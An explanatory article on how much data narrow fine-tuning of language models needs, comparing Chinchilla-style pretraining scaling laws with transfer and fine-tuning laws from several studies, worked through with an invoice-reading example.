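# How much data a narrow fine-tuned model needs, and how that compares with scaling laws

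## Why scaling laws seem to demand far more data than fine-tuning uses

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. It handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. A large model has many billions of them. Pretraining is the first and most general stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. All later training is called post-training. Some of it turns the pretrained model into a general assistant. A developer can also use it to train the model further on one task or one small family of tasks, which produces a narrow fine-tuned model.

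The amount of data needed to specialise a model affects the cost, since good examples of a task often have to come from people who know the task. It also affects forecasts of how quickly AI will take over particular jobs. Scaling laws from pretraining research seem to offer a way to judge how much data is enough. They are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, its data or its computing budget. By that standard, even a dataset of tens of millions of examples looks tiny, though whether the comparison is meaningful depends on what the laws describe.

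Suppose a developer wants a model to read a supplier's invoice and write out, in a fixed format, who is owed, how much and by when. Pretraining has already exposed the model to many invoices, currencies and date formats. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer pairs each invoice in a set with the correct record and trains the model to reproduce the record from the invoice. Each pair is one example. In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies invoices and a way to score answers, such as a program that checks them against the accounts. The model makes many attempts, called rollouts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Because reinforcement learning needs a checker where supervised fine-tuning needs written answers, a count of examples for one method does not apply to the other. The puzzle about scaling laws is easiest to see with supervised fine-tuning.

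### The pretraining law

Scaling laws predict a model's error, called the loss. For each token in a text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 1.97, for instance, is equivalent to giving the correct token a probability of about one in seven each time.

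The best-known law comes from the AI company DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on between 5 and 500 billion tokens, and fitted the final losses with

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still suffer, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the penalty for having a model of finite size: even a perfectly trained one falls short of the ideal. B/D^b is the penalty for having trained on a finite amount of text. The last two terms together are the reducible loss, the part that a larger model or more data could remove. The power b is the data exponent, and a smaller b means that the data penalty shrinks more slowly as data grows.

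The published coefficients were slightly off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, rebuilt 240 of the data points from a figure in the original paper and refitted the curve. They put the data exponent at 0.366, where the original fit had 0.285, and one of the original team's lead researchers confirmed that their fitting procedure had stopped too early. The corrected law is

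L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the size penalty is 0.081 and the data penalty is 0.075, for a total loss of about 1.97. Doubling the data to 2.8 trillion tokens multiplies the data penalty by 2^−0.366, or 0.78, which lowers the loss by 0.017. Doubling again, to 5.6 trillion, lowers it by only 0.013, even though it adds twice as much text as the first doubling. Under a power law, every doubling removes the same fraction of the remaining data penalty, so each one requires more text than the last and lowers the loss by less. Halving the data penalty takes about 6.7 times the data at the corrected exponent and about 11 times at the original one, so the correction matters when budgeting for data.

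Older scaling laws, which OpenAI researchers published in 2020, seem to require even more data. According to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), they imply that data grows as roughly the 11th power of accuracy, defined as one over the loss, so halving the loss would take about 2,000 times as much data. Part of the difference is that this figure applies to the whole loss, while the calculation above covered only the part that more data can remove.

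In arguments about AI, "diminishing returns" also has a looser meaning, which the writer Gwern's note *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* describes as a complaint that results have fallen below the known scaling laws. Commenting on Econlib's *The Importance of Diminishing Returns* (2024), Gwern pointed out that researchers had long since measured the severe diminishing returns and used those power laws to design their models. For fine-tuning, the useful sense is the ordinary one, which is how much less the next batch of examples improves the model than the last batch did.

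### Twenty tokens per parameter

Hoffmann and colleagues wanted the law so they could decide how to divide a fixed amount of training compute between model size (N) and training data (D). Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a training run uses, roughly 6 × N × D. With compute fixed, a developer who wants a bigger model must train it on less text. The compute-optimal split is the one that gives the lowest loss for that amount of compute.

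The law yields that split with a little algebra. Make the model 1% larger at fixed compute, and the token count has to drop by 1%. The size penalty then falls by about a% of itself, while the data penalty rises by about b% of itself. At the best split the two changes cancel, so

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

At 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the corrected coefficients give 0.0283 on the left and 0.0275 on the right, so the two sides nearly balance. Because a and b are also nearly equal, the best N and the best D grow at almost the same rate as compute increases, and their ratio stays near 20 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues themselves projected 20.2 billion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and 21.2 trillion for one with 1 trillion.

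DeepMind tested the rule by training Chinchilla, a model with those parameter and token counts, using the same compute it had spent on an earlier model, Gopher. Gopher had four times as many parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, against Gopher's 60.0%. This is strong evidence about how to divide a pretraining budget, though it rests on a single pair of models at that scale.

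### The 2021 question

The puzzle about fine-tuning predates Chinchilla. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo raised it in April 2021 in *How do scaling laws work for fine-tuning?*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. The post starts from the use of scaling laws in Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), which tried to estimate when AI might transform the economy. Cotra explained to Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that the report's central scenarios assume a model roughly the size of the human brain and extrapolate the cost of training it. Kokotajlo took the report to mean that a model with ten times the parameters needs about ten times the data. On that reading, a model with 10^14 parameters, about the size of a brain, would need about 10^13 data points.

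A month earlier, though, Lu, Grover and colleagues (2021), in *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, had adapted a model pretrained on ordinary language to other kinds of data while leaving its main layers frozen. According to Kokotajlo, this changed only 0.1% of the parameters. He considered whether fine-tuning therefore counts as training a network a thousand times smaller, which would need a thousand times less data. He guessed not, but could not say why.

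Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, guessed that the answer was mostly yes, though not with those exact numbers, but he gave reasons for thinking that it changed little. The models still have to be pretrained. Shah also suspected that the adapted models were weak for their size, perhaps no better than models trained from scratch that were orders of magnitude smaller. If so, the fair comparison might be between training a model from scratch and pretraining one a hundred times larger to fine-tune a small part of it (Shah stressed that these numbers were invented). Finally, scaling-law papers mostly study compute-optimal runs, whereas Lu and colleagues had probably trained until the models stopped improving.

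Another respondent, Charlie Steiner, thought the data requirement might plausibly resemble a smaller model's, but he doubted the compute savings because tuning a few weights still requires running every example through the whole network. Kokotajlo agreed but replied that a thousandth of the examples would still mean a thousandth of the compute. Steiner also questioned the premise that a smaller model needs proportionally fewer training steps, and he doubted that the frozen-weights result would hold up after other researchers tuned the training properly.

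None of them had a measurement to settle the question, and the "mostly yes" is the weakest part of the exchange. In the pretraining law, N is the size of a network trained from scratch, whereas the 0.1% of weights in Kokotajlo's question adjust a network that already works. If the number of tuned weights played the role of N, tuning more of them should noticeably lower the loss. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), summarizing later fine-tuning experiments, reports that adding trainable parameters helps little, while starting from a larger pretrained model helps more than collecting extra examples does. The untuned weights seem to matter too, so there is little reason to shrink the data requirement in proportion to the tuned fraction.

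### Thirty million examples, counted both ways

If we take "tens of millions" to mean thirty million examples, 10^13 data points is about 330,000 times as many.

That calculation counts each example as one data point, but the pretraining law counts tokens. If an invoice and its record together run to 1,000 tokens, thirty million such examples contain 30 billion tokens, and the factor drops to about 330. The choice of unit can even determine whether there is enough data. Kokotajlo's thousandfold discount lowers the requirement to 10^10 data points. Thirty million examples are then about 330 times too few if each example is a data point, but about three times the requirement if each token is. Cotra's framework does not define a data point as always being an example or a token. In one of its scenarios, as Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains, a single data point covers several years of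 experience.

A brain-sized model is also an odd choice for reading invoices. For a model of 70 billion parameters the rule gives 1.4 trillion tokens, of which 30 billion is about 2%. For one of 1.5 billion parameters it gives 30 billion, and there is no shortfall at all. The length of an example moves the result just as far:

| Tokens per example | Tokens in 30 million examples | Share of the rule's amount, 1.5 billion parameters | Share of the rule's amount, 70 billion parameters |
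|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.36 billion | 1.2% | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 30 billion | 100% | 2% |
| 20,000 | 600 billion | 2,000% | 43% |

A dozen tokens might be a short message and its one-word label, and 20,000 the full record of a programming job. At about 47,000 tokens apiece, thirty million examples would match Chinchilla's entire training set. The bare statement that a dataset has thirty million examples therefore says very little about how it compares with the rule. (The rule in its 2022 form would also make the original puzzle worse: a model of 10^14 parameters would call for about 2 × 10^15 tokens, two hundred times Kokotajlo's figure.)

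### Why the shortfall proves little

Even if the invoice dataset is only 2% of the compute-optimal amount for the chosen model, that doesn't mean the model will be badly undertrained or that fine-tuning has done better than the scaling laws predict.

If the developer did start from scratch, training a 70-billion-parameter model on 30 billion tokens would take about 1.26 × 10^22 operations, and the corrected law predicts a loss of 2.21. (At 0.43 tokens per parameter, this is near the edge of what the law can describe. Besiroglu and colleagues set aside five runs, all below 0.4, whose losses came out far too high.) Nearly the same compute would train a 10-billion-parameter model on 205 billion tokens, for a predicted loss of 2.13. The rule therefore favors the smaller model. It implies that the first plan wastes compute, but not that the larger model would fail to learn. Kokotajlo's own statement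 of the premise included this point: without the extra data, "you are wasting your compute".

The amount of data the formula requires for a given loss depends on the size of the model, so the formula also sets no single minimum. Under the corrected law, a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 620 billion tokens to reach a loss of 2.00. A model with 280 billion parameters needs only about 300 billion tokens, though training it takes nearly twice the compute.

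Developers depart from the rule of twenty tokens per parameter in both directions when they want to economise on something else. Van Duijn and colleagues list GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, at about 1.7 tokens per parameter, and Meta's Llama 3 8B at about 1,875. GPT-3 worked with far fewer tokens than the rule recommends. Meta used far more for Llama 3 8B because a small model is cheap to run, and it was willing to spend more on training to get one. Van Duijn and colleagues stress that twenty tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimising training loss at a fixed training budget.

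The Chinchilla laws give the compute-optimal trade-off between data and parameters, but as a commenter on Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) pointed out, this is not the cost-optimal trade-off when data has its own price. Web text is cheap per token, but someone building an invoice reader needs invoices that a bookkeeper has checked by hand, and checking thirty million of them could well cost more than the computing. When data is that expensive, it can make sense to use a large model with few examples, even though that is far from compute-optimal.

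Most importantly, the rule applies to a model that starts with random weights. A model being fine-tuned has already been trained on trillions of tokens, so the invoice examples don't have to teach it English or what a due date is. The loss in the formula is also an average over general text, and no value of it corresponds to reading 99% of invoices correctly. Thirty million examples are therefore "far less than scaling laws call for" only in the narrow sense that they may well contain fewer tokens than a developer would choose for pretraining a large model from scratch on a fixed compute budget, which is not the goal of fine-tuning.

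### What remains to measure

The developer wants to know how accurate the model will be after training on a given number of invoices, which depends partly on the head start it gets from pretraining. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) proposed measuring this head start as "effective data transferred", the extra task data that a model of the same size trained from scratch would need to match the pretrained one. Thirty million more invoices may be far more than the job requires if pretraining is equivalent to a billion invoices, but they may be badly needed if it is equivalent to ten thousand.

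The rest of the answer is the slope, meaning how much the error falls each time the invoice set doubles. Fine-tuning has its own data exponent, which the pretraining law does not determine, so using the pretraining value of 0.366 would be a guess. Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty (2025) reviewed more than 50 studies in *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law* and warn that scaling laws do not always carry over from one training strategy to another.

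The head start and the slope can vary independently. If the head start is large and the slope is shallow, a few thousand invoices would provide nearly all the possible benefit, and a million more would add little. Collecting more would remain useful if the head start were small and the slope steep. Both values are also likely to differ between tasks. Epoch AI's *Scaling Laws Literature Review* found no simple universal law for transfer between arbitrary tasks. When two tasks are similar enough, performance on one closely tracks performance on the other, but when they are very different, the details of the network and its training matter a great deal. Invoices are ordinary business prose with some numbers, so transfer to them is probably relatively easy.

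## How pretraining stands in for task data

Hernandez and colleagues measured how much pretraining helps by training the same networks from different starting points. The networks were transformers, the type behind most language models. Some started with random weights and trained only on Python code, while others were pretrained on English text and then fine-tuned on Python. The researchers varied the model size and the amount of Python over four orders of magnitude each, trained every model until it stopped improving, and measured its loss on Python code it had not seen in training.

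The effective data transferred, D_T, is here the extra Python that the model trained from scratch needed to match the fine-tuned one. In one case, the researchers fine-tuned a model with 40 million parameters on 300,000 characters of Python. A model trained from scratch needed about a thousand times as much Python to perform as well, so pretraining on English had the same effect as adding roughly 300 million characters of Python.

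While Python was scarce, a power law described the results well:

D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

D_F is the size of the fine-tuning set in characters and N is the number of parameters. For models pretrained on text, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38. The law gives a multiple of about 470 for the 40-million-parameter example, so it can miss a single measurement by a factor of two. For models pretrained on an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages, k is 210,000, α is 0.096 and β is the same. These models had a bigger head start when there was very little Python, because k is larger, but the head start grew less as Python was added, because α is smaller.

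The value of pretraining grows with the task data, plausibly because a pretrained model needs some Python before it can use what it learned from English to write Python, and a model trained from scratch has nothing comparable to draw on.

The English text might have contained stray Python. Before any fine-tuning, the larger models did about as well as if they had trained on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the text. To test whether stray code explained the original result, Hernandez and colleagues added that much Python to the pretraining data. If it did, adding the same amount again should have doubled the effective data. The effective data rose 4.5-fold instead, so most of the original benefit must have come from the English.

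### The value of pretraining for a large model

For a model with 100 billion parameters, N^0.38 is about 15,100, and multiplying by k gives 2.9 × 10^8. If the developer has 10^8 characters of task data, raising that to the power 0.18 gives 27.5, so D_T is 7.9 billion characters, or 79 times the task data. If the developer instead has 30 million examples of 1,000 characters each, or 3 × 10^10 characters in total, D_T rises only to 22 billion characters, which is less than the task data.

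| Examples of 1,000 characters | Value of text pretraining, in characters | As a multiple of the task data | Multiple for pretraining on text and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5.2 billion | 520 | 1,500 |
| 100,000 | 7.9 billion | 79 | 190 |
| 1 million | 12 billion | 12 | 23 |
| 10 million | 18 billion | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| 30 million | 22 billion | 0.74 | 1.07 |

Text pretraining and the task examples contribute equally to the model's effective data at about 21 million examples. Below that, most of the effective data comes from pretraining, and new examples add to the total slowly. A 300-fold increase in examples, from 100,000 to 30 million, raises the total effective data only 6.5-fold, from 8 billion characters to 52 billion.

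The bottom row of the table is the least trustworthy. Hernandez and colleagues fitted the law only where the amount of Python was at most a tenth of what a model of that size would need to come within about 1% of its best possible loss. There, D_T is much larger than D_F, so a result with D_T below D_F suggests that the formula is being used outside that range. They found that the fit broke down with more data, especially for models pretrained partly on code. Their entire Python collection was 22 billion characters, and they described a calculation for a model the size of GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) as extrapolating by two orders of magnitude. A larger model can use more data before its loss levels off, so the low-data range may extend further for it, but the study didn't include a model large enough to check.

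The amount of pretraining is a bigger problem for anyone applying these numbers today. The English corpus was only 24 billion characters, or around 6 billion tokens. A D_T of 22 billion would mean each character of English was nearly as useful as a character of Python, which is hard to believe. Current models train on trillions of tokens, including a great deal of Python and many invoices, so pretraining could replace far more task data for them than the table suggests. The law has no term for the quantity of pretraining data, so it can't be used to estimate the difference. *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale* (2026), a theoretical paper, does model that quantity, and in its analysis more pretraining data reduces the number of task examples a model needs.

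The fine-tuning in these experiments was also more like pretraining than the invoice task is. The models learned to predict raw code, with no separate inputs and target answers, and Hernandez and colleagues said it was unclear how far the results would carry over to supervised or reinforcement learning. The basic pattern has held in at least one very different field. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) applied the same kind of law to transformers that interpret heart recordings. Fine-tuning reduced the data needed on all six tasks, most when the task closely resembled the pretraining.

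### Trading model size against examples

In the text-to-Python law, β is about twice α. Making the model ten times larger multiplies D_T by 2.4, and collecting a hundred times more Python multiplies it by 2.3. These similar gains are why a tenfold larger model was worth about a hundredfold more fine-tuning data.

The exchange rate depends heavily on the pretraining. With the exponents for text and code, a tenfold larger model would be worth about 9,000 times more data, because additional Python does so little to increase D_T. Neither figure is a good general rule. (D_T also compares each model with a from-scratch model of its own size, so two models with equal D_T don't necessarily have equal loss.)

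Hernandez and colleagues held the amount of Python code fixed and increased the size of the model. Models trained from scratch soon stopped improving because they had learned what they could from the data, but pretrained models kept getting better. A developer who has no more invoices to train on can therefore still gain by switching to a larger pretrained model, whereas training a larger model from scratch on the same invoices would not help.

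Hernandez and colleagues suggested an inexpensive way to choose between a larger model and a larger dataset. The developer fine-tunes on 1% and 10% of the existing examples to see how much the additional data helped, then fine-tunes models of several sizes on the full set and compares the gains. This test is probably the most useful part of the study, because it doesn't depend on the Python coefficients holding for invoices.

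### When pretraining gets in the way

When Python data was plentiful, pretraining hurt the smallest models. On the larger datasets, a model with one million parameters did better when trained from scratch than when pretrained on text and then fine-tuned. The small fine-tuned models did not catch up even with 10 or 100 times the data that would normally bring a model of their size close to its best loss. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification, based on the idea that pretraining can set the weights in a way that is hard for later training to undo. The power law cannot describe this outcome because its D_T is never negative.

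The researchers had used training settings chosen for learning English from scratch, and they said that better settings might solve the problem or that large models might not have it. Later work has found related effects in larger models, though the causes may differ.

Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, saw a similar reversal without a separate fine-tuning stage. They trained models with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters on code alone and on mixtures of code and ordinary language. Adding ordinary language improved performance on code when code was limited but harmed it when code was abundant.

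In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) compared 2-billion-parameter models trained from scratch in one human language with models fine-tuned in that language after multilingual pretraining. Fine-tuning was ahead at first, but training from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Thirty million examples would have to average about 4,800 tokens each to reach the bottom of that range. This crossover comes later for larger models, and the fitted relationship implies that ten times the parameters would require about 4.5 times the tokens. Longpre and colleagues caution that the crossover also depends on what the multilingual model trained on and for how long. Still, these results suggest that a developer would need a dataset on the scale of pretraining before training from scratch made sense.

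A developer with a small dataset could also find that more pretraining makes the fine-tuned model worse. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, saved at different points in its pretraining. More pretraining always improved the model before fine-tuning. But after fine-tuning to follow instructions, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did 2 to 3% worse on several tests than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion.

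The decline began at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 2,500 per parameter. A 7-billion-parameter model showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter. The saved copies also differed in their learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, so Springer and colleagues repeated the experiment under controlled conditions with models of 15 to 90 million parameters and found the same effect. After longer pretraining, a change of a given size to the weights did more damage, even when the change was random noise.

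Much of that damage was to abilities outside the fine-tuning task. When Springer and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-1B to answer questions about images, its score on that task kept rising with more pretraining, while some of its other abilities suffered. Someone who only needs a model to read invoices may not mind if it gets worse at general reasoning questions. But in the instruction-following experiment, the score on the target task fell too.

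Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute part of the fragility to the learning rate schedule. Developers usually reduce the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which leaves the model at a point where small changes to the weights raise the loss more steeply. If that is right, the number of pretraining tokens is only part of the explanation, and a different schedule might avoid some of the harm.

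Including the task data in pretraining may also help. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) argues that developers who rely on fine-tuning alone need a larger model to match one that had the specialist data mixed into its pretraining. The smaller model can cost less overall once it has handled enough requests. However, most developers of an invoice reader can't afford to pretrain a model.

### The transfer gap

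Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, added the missing term for the amount of pretraining and modelled the loss directly:

L = (A × p^−α + G) × f^−β + E

Here p is the number of pretraining steps, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, and α and β are exponents unrelated to those in the Python law. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data of both kinds. As pretraining continues, A × p^−α shrinks towards zero, but G, the transfer gap, stays constant. G sets how much reducible loss even unlimited pretraining would leave for the task data to remove. A better pretrained model can provide most of the reduction in loss if G is small, but the developer has to collect examples if it is large.

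Barnett took the formula from a 2021 study of image models by Mikami and colleagues and tested it on one language model with 2.8 billion parameters. The model belongs to Pythia, a family whose developers published copies saved throughout pretraining. Barnett used 15 of these checkpoints, which had been trained on between 0.5 billion and 300 billion tokens. He fine-tuned each one on ten amounts of data from each of five datasets, for 750 runs in total. The amounts ranged from 10 to 1,100 tokens, or at most a page or two of text.

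The datasets ranged in familiarity from the Enron emails, which were already in Pythia's pretraining data, to the genome of a house cat. The mathematics papers and the statistics textbook appeared after the pretraining data was collected. The fictional encyclopedia consisted of biographies from a fantasy world, which the language model GPT-3.5 wrote for the study. The final column below shows the reducible loss that would remain after unlimited pretraining and 1,100 tokens of fine-tuning, calculated from the fitted values.

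| Dataset | Transfer gap G | Fine-tuning exponent β | Irreducible loss E | Reducible loss left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional encyclopedia | 2.570 | 0.123 | 0.538 | 1.09 |
| Statistics textbook | 1.305 | 0.126 | 1.367 | 0.54 |
| Enron emails | 0.595 | 0.159 | 1.373 | 0.20 |
| Cat genome | 0.548 | 0.228 | 2.677 | 0.11 |
| Mathematics papers | 0.166 | 0.059 | 1.758 | 0.11 |

The pretraining exponent varied much less, from 0.61 to 0.76. Pretraining therefore approached its limit at a similar rate on every dataset, but the limits were very different.

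The encyclopedia and the mathematics papers show why this matters for a budget. At the last checkpoint, after 143,000 steps, the pretraining term for the encyclopedia is 0.05, compared with a gap of 2.57, so unlimited further pretraining would remove only about 2% of the reducible loss. Doubling the fine-tuning data would remove 8%. For the mathematics papers, unlimited further pretraining would remove about 20%, and doubling the fine-tuning data only 4%. General text doesn't contain the history of an invented kingdom, so it makes sense that the encyclopedia depends more on its own data.

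DNA looks nothing like the text that Pythia trained on, and Barnett expected a large gap for the cat genome, but the gap is smaller than for the Enron emails. His explanation is that the genome has a high irreducible loss and therefore little structure to learn. He compares it to a list of random digits. Once a model has learned that the digits are random, it can do no better, so pretraining appears to transfer almost perfectly. A small gap can thus mean either that pretraining taught the model most of the task or that there was hardly anything to learn.

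That explanation relies on the fitted value of E, an estimate of the loss with unlimited data based on at most 1,100 tokens. The genome may contain structure that a model would need far more than 1,100 tokens to learn, and that structure would be included in E as irreducible loss. Barnett's own tests give some reason for doubt, since a version of the formula without E predicted unseen results on the encyclopedia data just as well, and the genome results were the most erratic of the five. The ordering of the text datasets is more believable than the genome's place among them, but it is still puzzling that the emails have a much larger gap than the mathematics papers, even though the emails were in the pretraining data.

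### Revisions to the formula

Barnett's formula assumes that the fine-tuning exponent is the same however long the pretraining lasted. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, found that it isn't. They pretrained small models on web text, continued training them on billions of tokens of code or mathematics, and compared several formulas for the final loss. The best was

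L = A × D1^−α1 × D2^(−α2 + α3 log D1) + E

where D1 is the number of tokens in the first stage and D2 the number in the second. More pretraining lowers the loss at the start of the second stage. But it also shrinks the exponent on D2, so each further token of code or mathematics helps less. When Liew and Kato left out runs and predicted them from the rest, this formula had an error 30% lower than Barnett's for code and 48% lower for mathematics.

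A simpler formula with a fixed exponent and no transfer gap also did slightly better than Barnett's on both. This doesn't rule out transfer gaps. Barnett's own estimate of the gap for mathematics papers was close to zero, with a confidence interval that included zero, and web text may be good preparation for both subjects. A dataset like the fictional encyclopedia would be a harder test of the simpler formula.

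Liew and Kato connect the shrinking exponent to ossification. In their formula the effect is gradual, and a model with less pretraining should eventually overtake one with more. They looked for that crossover by training a very small model on up to about 2,000 tokens per parameter, but the results were too noisy to show whether it happens. Their largest models had a billion parameters. They also left out instruction tuning, which typically uses millions of tokens or fewer, because its scaling is harder to analyse. Most narrow fine-tuning also uses that little data, so it is uncertain how much the exponent shrinks for a developer with a few thousand invoices.

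Work on images has not settled on a formula either. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning*, trained image classifiers with 2.5 to 38 million parameters and modelled their error as a sum of separate terms for limited pretraining data, model size and fine-tuning data. They concluded that pretraining data mattered most and fine-tuning data least. In such a sum, an extra thousand labelled pictures reduces the error by the same amount however much pretraining the model had. That conflicts with the other laws, and an additive formula fitted the language results worst in Liew and Kato's comparison.

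Some of the image estimates are also implausible. For CIFAR10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, the fitted pretraining exponent is 10.1, which would mean doubling the pretraining data cuts that penalty about a thousandfold. The exponents for the other three datasets were between 0.41 and 0.62. Two of those three, ImageNet100 and TinyImageNet, were drawn from ImageNet, which also supplied the pretraining pictures, so they provide little evidence about transfer to unfamiliar material.

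Barnett studied only one size of model, but he suspected that larger models have smaller transfer gaps. The image research offers some support for this. Sengupta and colleagues note that Mikami and colleagues found smaller gaps in larger image models that were pretrained on synthetic pictures and fine-tuned on real ones. If the same is true of language models, Barnett's figures overstate how much task data many current models need, because those models are far larger than the 2.8-billion-parameter model he studied.

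A developer also can't use the same distance between two kinds of data in both directions. Hernandez and colleagues described the closeness they measured as directed, meaning that English might prepare a model for Python better than Python would for English. Longpre and colleagues estimated how much each of dozens of languages helps with each of the others, and across all pairs they found almost no correlation between the benefit in one direction and the benefit in the other. Related languages that shared a script were an exception and tended to help each other about equally. *Knowledge Transfer Scaling Laws for 3D Medical Imaging* (2026) found a similar asymmetry among six kinds of medical scan.

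## How fast returns to fine-tuning data diminish

To find the slope for fine-tuning, researchers have to fine-tune models on datasets of many sizes and record the loss at each size. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this with up to 25 million examples in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*.

They pretrained their own models, with 1 to 16 billion parameters, on text in English and German or in English and Chinese. They then fine-tuned them on three tasks: translating English into German, translating English into Chinese, and summarising articles in four languages. Some runs used full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight. Others used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small set of added ones, called an adapter. The rest used prompt tuning, which trains only a short string of artificial tokens placed before the input.

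One formula described all three methods:

L = A × X^−α × D_f^−β + E

D_f is the number of fine-tuning examples and β is the data exponent. X is whichever other factor the researchers varied, such as the number of parameters or the amount of pretraining text, and α is its exponent. E is again the irreducible loss. Because the terms multiply, doubling the examples cuts the reducible loss by the same fraction in small and large models, which isn't true of the additive law that Yang and colleagues fitted to image classifiers. When Zhang and colleagues varied model size, the multiplicative version predicted held-out runs better than the additive one on both translation tasks but very slightly worse on summarisation, so the evidence for it was modest.

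For full fine-tuning, the data exponent was 0.15 for German, 0.14 for Chinese and 0.087 for summaries. For LoRA, it was between 0.025 and 0.081. All are well below the pretraining exponent.

### The price of an improvement

Suppose a developer wants to bring the reducible loss down to a fraction r of its present value. The data has to grow by a factor k for which k^−β = r, so

k = r^(−1/β)

Cutting the reducible loss by 10% means r = 0.9, and halving it means r = 0.5.

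| Training | Examples | Data exponent | Removed by doubling the data | Data for a 10% cut | Data to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, full | 100,000 to 4.5 million | 0.15 | 10% | 2.0 times | 100 times |
| Chinese, full | 1 to 25 million | 0.14 | 9% | 2.1 times | 140 times |
| Summaries, full | 100,000 to 900,000 | 0.087 | 6% | 3.4 times | 2,900 times |
| German, LoRA | 8,000 to 100,000 | 0.081 | 5% | 3.7 times | 5,200 times |
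| Summaries, LoRA | 8,000 to 100,000 | 0.03 | 2% | 34 times | 10 billion times |
| Chinese, LoRA | 8,000 to 100,000 | 0.025 | 2% | 68 times | 1 trillion times |
| Pretraining, original fit | | 0.285 | 18% | 1.4 times | 11 times |
| Pretraining, corrected fit | | 0.366 | 22% | 1.3 times | 7 times |

Small gains are practical at most of these exponents, but larger ones quickly become impractical because of the data they require. At an exponent of 0.15, a developer with 10,000 invoices needs about 10,000 more to remove a tenth of the reducible loss, and about a million in total to remove half of it.

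In the Chinese translation runs, going from 1 million to 25 million sentence pairs leaves 64% of the reducible loss. For the model with 1 billion parameters, the fitted law puts the total loss at about 1.42 with 1 million pairs and 1.26 with 25 million. The second million pairs lower the loss by 0.038, while the last 12.5 million lower it by 0.027, which is about one-eighteenth as much per pair.

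Even so, the curve had not flattened. Zhang and colleagues kept the 25-million-pair runs and the 16-billion-parameter models out of the fit and used them to test it. For full fine-tuning on Chinese, the predictions were off by an average of 0.0075. (They also capped the number of training steps, which allowed only about one and a half passes over 25 million pairs, so longer training might have got slightly more out of the largest set.)

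These datasets were small by the standard of twenty tokens per parameter, which works out to 20 billion tokens for a 1-billion-parameter model. The researchers cut each sentence at 256 tokens, so 25 million sentence pairs could hold at most 12.8 billion tokens, and probably held far fewer. A dataset can therefore be smaller than the compute-optimal amount for pretraining and still be far into diminishing returns for fine-tuning.

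### How far to trust the exponents

The comparison with pretraining is rough, partly because the studies describe their losses differently. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the log loss. Zhang and colleagues say they report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the log loss, and a power law in one is not exactly a power law in the other. But their numbers look more like log losses. Perplexity can't go below 1, yet most of the fitted values of E are below 1. A perplexity of 1.42 would also mean the model typically gave the correct Chinese token a probability of 70%, which is implausibly high for translation. If the figures are log losses, the exponents are easier to compare, but the pretraining law still describes loss on general text, while the fine-tuning laws describe loss only on the target text in translation and summarization.

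The exponent also depends on the estimate of E, the loss floor, which is a bigger problem. Over a limited range, a curve with a low floor and a small exponent can look almost the same as one with a higher floor and a larger exponent. For summaries, the LoRA fit has a floor of 0.2 and an exponent of 0.03, whereas the full fine-tuning fit has a floor of 0.98 and an exponent of 0.087. The second exponent is nearly three times the first, but the returns to more data are similar at 100,000 examples, where the two ranges meet. There, the fitted laws for the 1-billion-parameter model imply that doubling the data lowers the loss by about 0.04 with LoRA and 0.05 with full fine-tuning. The difference is larger on German, at about 0.026 with LoRA and 0.044 with full fine-tuning.

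The figures in the billions and trillions should therefore not be taken literally. When the exponent is that small, each doubling of the data lowers the loss by nearly the same amount, and the measured range doesn't show where the decline will stop.

Later estimates of the exponent differ by a factor of about six. Li, Liu and Xing (2025), in *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and found exponents of 0.051 for instruction following, 0.044 for code and 0.043 for mathematics. For each subject, they fitted five unknowns to five dataset sizes between 220,000 and 2 million tokens, so many other values could probably have fitted about as well.

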